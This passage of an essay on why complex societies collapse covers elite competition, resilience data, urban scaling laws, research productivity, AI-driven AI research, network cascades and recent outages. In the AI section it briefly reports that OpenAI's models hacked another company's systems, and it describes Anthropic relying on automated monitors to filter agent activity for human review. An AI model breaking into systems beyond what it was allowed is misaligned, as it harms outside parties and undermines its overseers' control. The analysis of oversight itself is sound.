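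Competition within the elite could also explain short-lived empires, without any rise in administrative costs. In the computer model of *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, farming populations grow until the elite runs out of positions for its members, and the state then breaks up. About 30 percent of the simulated states ended this way, including all the largest empires, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The first states to form would last about 500 years before such a crisis, but their successors, which started with larger populations, would last only about 200. The model shows that elite competition could produce a cycle of roughly the right length, but not that it did so in real empires.

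The speed at which societies recovered from shocks is better evidence that some of them weakened before they fell. A system close to a major change often takes longer to return to normal after a small disturbance, which researchers call critical slowing down. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, which included Chaco, went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each time, population and maize farming declined and violence increased. Before these crises, populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts. The first farmers of Europe showed the same pattern.

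*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* suggests why people might keep a failing system going for so long. The elite benefits from it, and everyone is reluctant to abandon buildings and rituals they have invested a lot in. When trust breaks, distrust can spread from person to person, and change comes quickly. This would explain a sudden fall after a long period of weakness, but it is hard to test elsewhere because most premodern states left no suitable data.

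### Practice at recovering

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied recovery over a much longer period. They combined data from 16 regions over 30,000 years and identified 154 population downturns. They tracked population by the number of radiocarbon dates from each period, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. They counted a downturn wherever that number fell significantly below the level that expected growth would produce.

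Let *b* be the level of activity at the start of a downturn, *x* the lowest level and *e* the level at the end. Riris and colleagues define resistance, which measures how little a population fell, and resilience, which measures how far it recovered:

- resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)
- resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

If activity falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90, resistance is 1 − 80/140, or about 0.43, and resilience is 80/50 − 1, or 0.6. A full recovery would give a resilience of 1. The resilience formula penalises a population that ends above its old level as much as one that ends the same amount below it. This produced 11 negative scores in central China, Korea and the Caribbean, even though populations there recovered faster than usual.

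The number of downturns per thousand years was the best predictor of both resistance and resilience. Populations that had downturns more often shrank less and recovered more fully. Frequency accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in resistance and 29 percent in resilience. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups and were also more resilient overall, according to Riris and colleagues. If farming societies were generally the more complex ones, this is evidence against a simple link between complexity and fragility.

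Cause and effect may also run the other way, with shallow downturns making downturns more frequent even if nobody learned anything from them. A population that dips slightly can recover and dip again within a century or two, while one in a deep slump for 500 years has no time for many more. Riris and colleagues found no clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns, which makes it harder to say what people might have learned.

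If the paper is right, a society that suppresses every small shock may be less prepared for a large one. The paper's example is the Norse in Greenland, who turned to a narrow diet of seafood. This protected them from crop failures but left them more exposed to a longer cooling of the North Atlantic. The forests MacKenzie describes had the same weakness.

But half of these downturns lasted 98 years or more, so they were hardly small shocks, and most people who saw one begin did not live to see it end. Any lessons would have had to survive in customs such as storing grain or moving herds. The findings are a reason to keep such customs going through good years, but they give little support to letting banks fail or power grids go down for practice.

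### Domination instead of complexity

In his book, Kemp blames domination and inequality for the fall of states. He uses the name "Goliath" for a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He prefers it to "civilisation", which suggests restraint and good conduct. He thinks Goliaths create the conditions for their own collapse. One of his examples is Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people that grew beside the Mississippi around 1050. It had a priestly ruling class that practised human sacrifice. A few decades later people began to leave, the population halved within fifty years, and eventually everyone abandoned the city and the surrounding region.

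Like Tainter, Kemp argues that many people were better off after a collapse. In the decade after Somalia's government fell, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30 percent, infant mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by almost 20 percent. Most indicators also improved relative to neighbouring countries. After Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up, ordinary people's tombs became richer, and the writer of a surviving poem complained that servants were speaking freely. Like Haldon and colleagues, Kemp blames the gloomy reputation of such periods partly on elite writers.

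These examples are good evidence that a collapse can benefit people, but they don't show what caused the collapse. Infant mortality might fall after a cruel government disappears, whether inequality, debt or a foreign invasion brought it down. A state can also survive while its people suffer. *The Social Burden of Resilience* uses cases such as the sixth-century Roman Empire to warn that focusing on the state's survival hides what happens to the rest of society.

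Before Kemp's book, Roman had raised a general objection to theories that blame class conflict. Elites mismanage things and people resent them throughout a society's history, so why would this destroy the society at one moment and not two centuries earlier? Kemp could answer that inequality builds up over time. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* describes a model in which inequality grows until factions leave the state, and the correction usually comes in large events, including complete collapse. This can happen in the model without a complex bureaucracy, so inequality alone could in principle cause collapse.

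The two causes are hard to separate because complex states have nearly always been unequal. By one estimate, inequality in the late western Roman Empire was about three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. Tainter would say that Roman taxpayers gave up on the state because it cost too much for what it did, and Kemp could reply that it cost too much because it served the rich. To decide between them, researchers would need to study complex societies with little domination. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Kemp's book, notes that cooperating hunter-gatherers built the great temple-like site of Göbekli Tepe. But a building project is far simpler than an empire, so this is weak evidence that a society can become very complex without rulers.

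The two explanations imply different remedies. If Kemp is right, sharing power and wealth more evenly would make a society safer even if it stayed just as complex. Under Tainter's explanation, sharing them would help only as far as it reduced the burden of complexity or kept people willing to bear it.

### From farming states to one industrial world

Scheffer and colleagues stopped at 1800 partly because many later states still exist. The other reason, which Scheffer gave to Resource, is that the dynamics of modern states are fundamentally different. This reason matters more, because survival analysis can handle unfinished lifespans. Scheffer also said that technology and international economic cooperation may have a stabilising effect, but he warned in a University of Exeter statement that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to what destabilised earlier ones.

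Kemp sees the modern world as a more intense version of the past. European hunter-gatherers in the ice age used about 4,000 calories of food and fuel per person per day, and Europeans now use about 230,000. Yet about two-thirds of the world's food energy still comes from wheat, rice and maize, and states still rule nearly all habitable land. Kemp is right that these similarities matter, but a 57-fold increase in energy use could change how a society responds to shocks, either because it has more to draw on in an emergency or because it can no longer manage with less.

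A more basic difficulty, as Bostrom points out, is that past collapses were local. The databases record the ends of individual states, so an average lifespan of 326 years implies a hazard of roughly 0.3 percent a year for a single state, not for industrial civilisation as a whole. The network of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean is a closer comparison. These states traded with and depended on one another, and from about 1200 BCE most of them fell or shrank within a century. But this is a single case, even though it involved many states. Some of the 324 states in the larger study fell together, so they are not 324 independent tests.

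The causes of past failures are therefore more useful than the rates, if those causes still operate. Elites still compete, and the richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth. But about 90 percent of the people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers, and many could go on feeding themselves without imperial rule. More than half of the world's population now lives in cities, so even the milder collapses of the past are a poor guide to how people would fare in a modern collapse.

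## Whether innovation can outrun the costs of complexity

People also create most new technology in cities. The standard reply to Tainter is that new technology can keep complexity from exhausting a society, as long as people always find the next coal or steam engine in time. Whether they can depends on how often such inventions are needed and whether researchers can keep up.

### How often a city needs an innovation

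Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, tried to calculate this for cities. They gathered data from the United States, Europe and China and found that many quantities follow a power law. If *N* is a city's population, *Y* is the quantity and *Y*₀ is a constant, then

*Y* = *Y*₀*N*^*β*

The exponent *β* describes how a quantity changes with a city's population. For American petrol stations it is 0.77, so a city twice as large has only about 1.7 times as many. It is 1.12 for total wages and 1.27 for new patents, so wages per person are about 9 percent higher in the larger city and new patents per person about 21 percent higher. Serious crime (1.16) and new AIDS cases (1.23) also rise faster than population.

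The growth model assumes that a city spends everything it produces on maintaining its people and adding new ones. If it takes resources *R* a year to maintain a person and *E* to add one, then *Y*₀*N*^*β* = *RN* + *E* × (change in *N* per year), which gives

change in *N* per year = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^*β* − (*R*/*E*)*N*

If *β* is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with output and the city stops growing, as an animal does at its adult size. If *β* equals 1, the city grows exponentially. If *β* is above 1, each new arrival raises output per person, so a growing city grows faster and faster, and the equation gives an infinite population at a finite date.

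No real city reaches the infinite size that the growth equation implies, because resources run out first. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that the shortage pushes the city into a state where output no longer covers upkeep. The city then shrinks, which lowers output per person and makes it shrink faster. To avoid this, people have to produce an innovation big enough to reset the constants in the equation and start a new cycle of growth.

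The time available in each cycle is roughly

*t* ≈ *E* / [(*β* − 1)*Y*₀*N*^(*β*−1)]

where *N* is the population at the start of the cycle. Because *N* is in the denominator, a bigger city has less time. Bettencourt and colleagues assume that *E*/*R* is about 20 years, the time a person takes to become productive, and get about 50*n*^(1−*β*) years for a city of *n* million people. The figure of 50 fits *β* = 1.1 and *Y*₀ = *R*. In the example below, the population doubles from one cycle to the next.

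| Population at start of cycle | Years until the next innovation must arrive |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 50.0 |
| 2 million | 46.7 |
| 4 million | 43.5 |
| 8 million | 40.6 |
| 16 million | 37.9 |
| 32 million | 35.4 |

Each interval is about 7 percent shorter than the one before. If the city could keep doubling forever, the intervals would add up to only about 750 years, and the city would need infinitely many innovations in that time. Over any realistic range of sizes, though, the intervals shorten slowly. A city would have to grow a thousandfold before the interval halved.

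The number of years is also very uncertain. With *β* = 1.2, which Bettencourt and colleagues give as typical for wealth and innovation, the same formula gives about 6 years instead of 50 for a city of a million people. And if *Y*₀ equalled *R*, a city of a million would produce four times what it needed for upkeep and grow by 15 percent a year. At best, the model supports only the claim that the intervals get shorter as cities grow.

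### From cities to civilisation

The exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same time, but the growth equation describes what happens to one city as it grows. These can differ, and *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* treats them as separate kinds of scaling. Wages may be higher in big cities partly because ambitious people move there who would have earned more than average anywhere. A city's wages may also rise over time because the whole country is getting richer, whatever happens to its population. The growth equation is supposed to describe fast-growing cities, but Bettencourt and West (2010), in *A unified theory of urban living*, acknowledged that it was unclear whether the pattern extends to cities developing extremely fast, as in China or India, where data were poor.

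Some of the exponents are imprecise too. The 95 percent confidence interval for the output of European cities runs from 1.09 to 1.46, and the time available would differ greatly between those two values. The historical evidence for shortening cycles comes largely from New York, whose population grew in successively shorter surges. The surges fit the formula well, with *β* at 1.09, but one city is a small sample.

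A more basic problem is that the equation turns every surplus into more people. Rich societies mostly spend their surplus on other things, and the growth rate of the world's population has been falling since the late 1960s without any collapse. When *β* is above 1, a city in the model either grows ever faster or shrinks ever faster, but many real cities have kept roughly the same population for decades.

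Bettencourt and colleagues think their conclusions very likely apply to other organisations, such as companies. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* extends them to whole planets. On this argument, a civilisation that becomes one connected global city will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them, unless it gives up growth in time. This might explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

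But unlike a civilisation, a city can draw food, fuel and talented people from elsewhere. If an inventor moves from a small town to a metropolis, the metropolis gains a patent that the town loses. The pattern also fails between countries. India has roughly 150 times as many people as Switzerland, so an exponent of 1.15 would make Indians about twice as rich as the Swiss, but they are far poorer. This is a good reason not to apply the exponents to a civilisation, though it doesn't refute the findings about cities, which concern cities within one national system.

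The city model also supports Tainter's argument less than it may seem to. Both imply that a society must keep innovating, but for different reasons, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Tainter thinks societies need new inventions because the returns on complexity fall. In the city model, returns rise with size, upkeep per person stays constant, and the trouble comes from growing too fast for the available resources.

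### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Whatever rate of innovation a society needs, it will struggle to meet it if each invention takes more work than the last. In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) tested this with American patents and found that patents per inventor had fallen since the 1970s while teams of inventors had grown. They concluded that it may be unwarranted to assume, as optimists usually do, that future innovation will be as productive as in the recent past.

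However, patent counts are a poor measure of innovation. One patent may protect a new kind of engine and another a slightly different bottle cap, and companies file more or fewer as the law and their competitors change. If a team of four produces one patent worth more than four older ones, patents per inventor will fall while real productivity rises.

According to Lab Manager, Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied American patent records going back to 1790 and found that fundamentally new technologies had become less frequent, but that most new patents had nearly always combined existing ideas. Many combinations are possible, since a thousand technologies can form almost 500,000 pairs, and adding one more technology creates another thousand.

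Combining more technologies also makes products more complex. *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off* (Benzell and Brynjolfsson, 2021) models this trade-off, using the example of a Swiss watch, which needs many precisely made parts that all depend on one another. If each part has a 99 percent chance of being sound, a product with 100 essential parts works about 37 percent of the time, and one with 200 works only 13 percent of the time. Manufacturers can compensate with better parts, but some of the gain from each invention then goes into coping with the complexity it added.

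Economists have better evidence on research productivity than patent counts. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured it by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35 percent a year. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor. On this measure, microprocessors are a clear case of diminishing returns, although Tainter had suggested them as a possible exception.

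Estimates of research productivity depend heavily on how progress is measured. Bloom and his co-authors count each doubling of transistor density as the same amount of progress, but the later doublings added far more transistors. Density rose about a millionfold over 40 years. If we count transistors added instead of doublings, each researcher became more than 50,000 times as productive. Deciding which researchers to count also involves some guesswork, because chip companies work on power consumption and reliability as well as density.

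Neither measure compares the benefit to society with the cost, which is the return that matters for Tainter's theory. A chip with a million times as many transistors isn't a million times as useful. But people found so many new uses for chips that the industry could easily afford 18 times as many researchers, and its research became less productive by one measure without making anybody poorer.

The number of human researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, as more countries educate more scientists, but the size of the population ultimately limits it. Two more 18-fold increases would require 324 times as many researchers as now.

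### Can machines do the research?

AI could remove that limit, because copying a program is much easier than raising and training a scientist. It could also start a feedback loop if AI systems did the research that improves AI systems.

Such a loop could speed up even if ideas keep getting harder to find. In the chip example, research effort grew by about 7 percent a year and density by about 35 percent, or five times as fast. If chips could have done their own research, progress would have accelerated without extra people as long as each 1 percent increase in density added more than about 0.2 percent to research effort.

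Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI improves faster and faster with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. In their main calculation this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows;
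- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI;
- how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms.

They put the first number at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs seem to have roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on their own.

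That gives a loop strength of about 0.6, which is too weak for the loop to sustain itself. But in the simplest version of the model, with the computing power for training held fixed, a loop of strength *s* eventually makes progress 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it would be without the loop, which is two and a half times as fast at 0.6.

This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent. That is below their 9 percent estimate, so the loop would already sustain itself. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, another of their listed estimates, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The 9 percent figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be overestimates. In a note for METR (2026),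 which measures AI capabilities, two of these researchers called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The best data on how much research AI does come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index the company published in September 2026. It showed Claude "leading" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

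The rise is striking, but the measure has weaknesses. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic was relying on Claude to judge Claude's own contribution. A share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster the research went, since the tasks left to humans may be the slow or important ones.

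The same question applies to Anthropic's figures on code. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with AI as without it, and Favaro and Clark think even that was somewhat high.

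Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If machines do a share *p* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating 80 percent of a job can therefore make it at most five times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

Claude seems to be strongest where someone else has set the goal. In April 2026, a Claude model told to speed up code that trains a small AI model made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Choosing what to do next is harder for it. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models for a better next step. The best model beat the human choice 64 percent of the time. But when the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the human had chosen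 well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

Outsiders can check little of this because, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Still, the available evidence fits the estimate that the loop is real but not yet self-sustaining. Todd also judges, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration.

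Even a self-sustaining loop need not produce infinite growth in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth requires the length of each cycle to fall rapidly towards zero. The city model has the same feature, since infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if they keep getting shorter. Training runs, experiments and chip factories all take time, so AI progress could become very fast without ever growing in this way. People may also deliberately slow it down. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked another company's systems.

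### What machine research would and wouldn't solve

Better AI research does not yet answer Tainter's argument, because machines would have to find cheaper energy, simpler administration or less wasteful industry to offset the costs of complexity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where success is easy to check, without improving much at tasks that matter to the wider economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

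Machine research also adds complexity. The software platform GitHub recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on track for about 14 billion in 2026. Its operators were struggling to add enough capacity. Some of that code will save work elsewhere, but much of it will need to be maintained, probably mostly by AI systems.

If machines' inventions let society support more layers of organisation, those layers will tend to stay, as Tainter observed, and the next crisis will require another invention. Suppose that invention is needed within 20 years but would take human researchers 50. People then couldn't stop using machine researchers without returning to the danger they were trying to escape. Using machines to escape Tainter's trap would therefore lead towards dependence on them, the other side of Treder's ridge.

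People can depend on machines without obeying them, as they already do with tractors and power stations. A cheaper solar cell would keep working after its owners switched off the AI that designed it, but someone would have to understand the design well enough to manufacture and repair it. Clark argues in his newsletter that we are already in the early stages of a period when science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of them.

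Anthropic already relies on machines to help supervise its AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and humans saw about 50 of those. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it leaves them dependent on machines to select which machine behaviour deserves their attention. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic's engineers could still go back to writing the code themselves, but after a generation of machine research, a society might have few people left who could take over the research.

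## How failures spread through connected systems

A society with plenty of energy and a steady flow of inventions can still break down if one failure sets off others. Nobody in MacKenzie's article could say when connections like the one between Homer-Dixon's two villages start to do more harm than good. Sociologists have looked for that point in accident reports, while ecologists, physicists and economists have calculated it for simplified systems.

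### Normal accidents

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They thought the system had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

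Each of these faults was fairly minor. Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack that a failure in one part quickly reaches the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a class can be postponed if the lecturer falls ill. Nuclear and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called their accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

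Extra safety devices help only partly, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers, who need people on the spot to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but also need central control and fixed drills because the system is tightly coupled.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" can combine centralised and decentralised management. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but when the deck gets busy, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant experience, and even junior sailors can stop a landing. Several people check the same thing, crews train constantly, and officers reward people for reporting their own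 mistakes.

This is good evidence that management can make accidents much rarer. It doesn't refute Perrow, because he claimed that accidents can't be eliminated, not that they happen often. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found many close calls in the American nuclear forces, which had an excellent safety record on paper. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and a wrongly wired alarm at another airfield sent pilots running to their nuclear-armed interceptors.

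An aircraft carrier also has one commander, one purpose and a budget that doesn't depend on profit. The world economy has none of these, so the Berkeley findings apply better to a single power station than to the connections between thousands of firms.

### When do more connections make a system unstable?

Nobody manages an ecosystem, but ecologists long assumed that complexity kept ecosystems stable. In 1955 Robert MacArthur argued that a food web is more stable when energy can take more paths through it. Robert May challenged this view in 1972 with a model of a random system.

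May's system has *S* parts, such as species. Any part affects any other with probability *C*, the connectance. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. Left alone, each part returns to its normal level at a rate *d*. In a large system, small disturbances die out only if

*σ*√(*SC*) < *d*

or *σ*√(*SC*) < 1 if *d* is set to 1. Each part feels the effects of about *SC* others. Some push it up and others push it down, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows with the square root of their number.

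With 100 species, a connectance of 0.1 and *σ* = 0.3, the left side is 0.95 and the system is barely stable. With 200 species it is 1.34, and a small disturbance grows. The larger system would be stable if its species had about half as many connections or weaker ones.

May gave no proof, and according to *Dynamical Behaviour of a Large Complex System*, Joel Cohen and Charles Newman later showed that the criterion can fail for some kinds of random system. Most critics have objected to the model's randomness, a debate that Thorne (2026) reviews in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*. When a predator gains from its prey, the prey loses, so the two effects have opposite signs. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang added this to May's model in 2012, and the stability condition became *σ*√(*SC*)(1 + *ρ*) < *d*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two effects. If *ρ* is −0.5, the left side for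 the 200 species falls from 1.34 to 0.67, and the system is stable again. Thorne also shows that only the imbalance between the two effects can destabilise a system, and that exactly balanced exchanges can't, however many or strong they are.

May's result therefore shows that large complex systems need some kind of structure to last, not that they must fail. May wanted ecologists to look for the "devious strategies" of nature, a phrase quoted in *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026). Instability in his sense also needn't mean collapse, since a disturbed system may settle into another state. Ecosystems and economies that have lasted a long time probably have some stabilising structure, but a new kind of connection, such as the same software in every bank, has no such record of lasting.

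### Two networks that need each other

In May's model the parts fluctuate but never stop working. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, consider parts that can fail outright. In their example, power stations supply electricity to the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

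Suppose some power stations fail. The computers they supply lose power, which breaks the communication network into pieces. Computers outside the largest piece stop working, so the stations that depend on them shut down, which cuts more stations off from the rest of the grid. This cascade continues until what remains of both networks stays connected or no large connected part is left.

Let *p* be the share of nodes (stations or computers) that survive the initial damage, *a* the average number of links per node, and *P* the share still working at the end. For large networks with random links, the equations reduce to

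- one network: *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*aP*))
- two interdependent networks: *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*aP*))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a surviving node has a connection to the main cluster. It is squared for the pair because a node and its partner each need such a connection. With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes lost at first | Still working, one network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
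|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears when *p* falls to 1/*a*, after a loss of 75 percent. The pair fails when *p* falls to 2.4554/*a*, after a loss of about 39 percent. Just above that threshold 31 percent of the nodes still work, and just below it almost none do.

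Buldyrev and colleagues found that having a few highly connected hubs makes a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to random damage, although it makes a single network more resistant. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and fail when that node fails.

The collapse is abrupt because every node depends completely on its partner, with no backup or repairs. Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin later found that the failure becomes gradual if the coupling between the networks is weak enough. A battery in a phone mast weakens the coupling, as does a power station that staff can run by hand.

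### Supply chains

Firms usually have backup because they can buy from more than one supplier. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) examines how much this helps. Each firm in the model needs *m* different inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Every supply relationship works with probability *x*, called the relationship strength. The suppliers also need inputs of their own, and this continues through many layers of production.

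If a share *r* of suppliers can produce, the chance that a given supplier both produces and delivers is *xr*. The chance that at least one of *n* suppliers does so is 1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*, and a firm needs this for all *m* inputs. In a very deep supply chain, a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so the share of working firms must satisfy

*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*)^*m*

With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the threshold is easy to find. Write *u* for *xr*. The equation becomes *u*/*x* = *u*²(2 − *u*)², so apart from the solution where nobody produces,

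1/*x* = *u*(2 − *u*)²

For *u* between 0 and 1, the right side is largest at *u* = 2/3, where it equals 32/27. If *x* is below 27/32, or about 0.84, the equation's only solution is zero. When *x* equals 27/32, *r* is (2/3) ÷ (27/32) = 64/81, or 79 percent. A tiny fall in the strength of relationships can therefore reduce the share of working firms from 79 percent to zero.

As with the paired networks, failure is abrupt because each firm needs more than one input at once. If each firm needed only one input and could get it from either of two suppliers, the share of working firms would be (2*x* − 1)/*x*², which falls smoothly to zero as *x* drops to 1/2.

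The abrupt drop also requires a very deep chain. The table gives the share of firms working after different numbers of layers, starting from producers that need no special supplier.

| Relationship strength *x* | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 87% | 83% | 79% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

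At 0.84, just below the threshold, output disappears only after about 50 layers. Few products can have that many consecutive stages of custom-made parts, because a firm that buys a standard part or has a full warehouse ends the chain. In a chain of 10 layers, a drop from 0.85 to 0.84 lowers output by about 4 percentage points. A drop to 0.80 lowers it much more, so output in shorter chains falls steeply below the threshold but doesn't collapse all at once.

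In the model, separate accidents matter less than shared ones. A fire at one factory hardly affects total output, because other firms continue, but a small fall in *x* throughout the economy can be disastrous. Elliott and colleagues give weaker courts, tighter credit and the Covid-19 pandemic as possible causes of such a fall. They also find that competing firms, each investing only to protect its own profits, can end up right at the threshold, where a planner would never put them.

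### Recent failures

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a shared failure of this kind. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a new file to the Windows computers it protects. The file required 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concluded that the company should have released such files in stages.

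Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to firms that run critical services (Insurance Journal, 2024). The fault reached all the computers from one source rather than spreading between them. Their failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and disrupted hospitals and banks.

The CrowdStrike outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, which together lost $5.4 billion, according to estimates by the insurer Parametrix reported in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Healthcare lost the most, at $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, but only 5 percent of Fortune 500 manufacturers were affected, Cyber Daily reported. Five days after the update, the number of Windows computers online with CrowdStrike's software was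 more than 97 percent of its earlier level, and after ten days it was about 99 percent, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Both percentages include computers that never crashed, so they don't show what share of the crashed computers had recovered.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade. The official investigation, summarised in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to excessive voltage. That morning, operators had damped a series of oscillations in the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada. Some generators help to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Losing them raised the voltage further, and within 20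 seconds protective equipment had disconnected generators producing another 1,655 megawatts. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and the grid collapsed.

Several defences failed for different reasons. Many wind and solar plants couldn't adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Operators had to manually switch on the devices that lower voltage, and they ran out of time. Automatic systems cut off customers, which helps when there is too little power but couldn't stop a cascade of excess voltage. Perrow had classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple. This grid seems to have been complex too, because sensible protections combined to make the failure worse.

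Spain and Portugal lost all of their load, about 31,500 megawatts, according to Digital Substation. Some early attempts to restart the grid failed, but operators had fully restored the Portuguese transmission system by 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one by 04:00, Power Peak Digest reported. The Spanish employers' federation CEOE put the losses at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1 percent of Spain's annual output.

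Nigeria's whole grid failed twice within a week in January 2026. The operator linked the first collapse, on 23 January, to several high-voltage lines disconnecting at the same time and the loss of some generators (Addeh and Uzoho, *Blackout as National Power Grid Collapses for First Time in 2026*, 2026). Restoration began 35 minutes later. Generation fell to zero again on 27 January (Nairametrics, *National grid collapses again, plunges Nigeria into nationwide blackout*, 2026).

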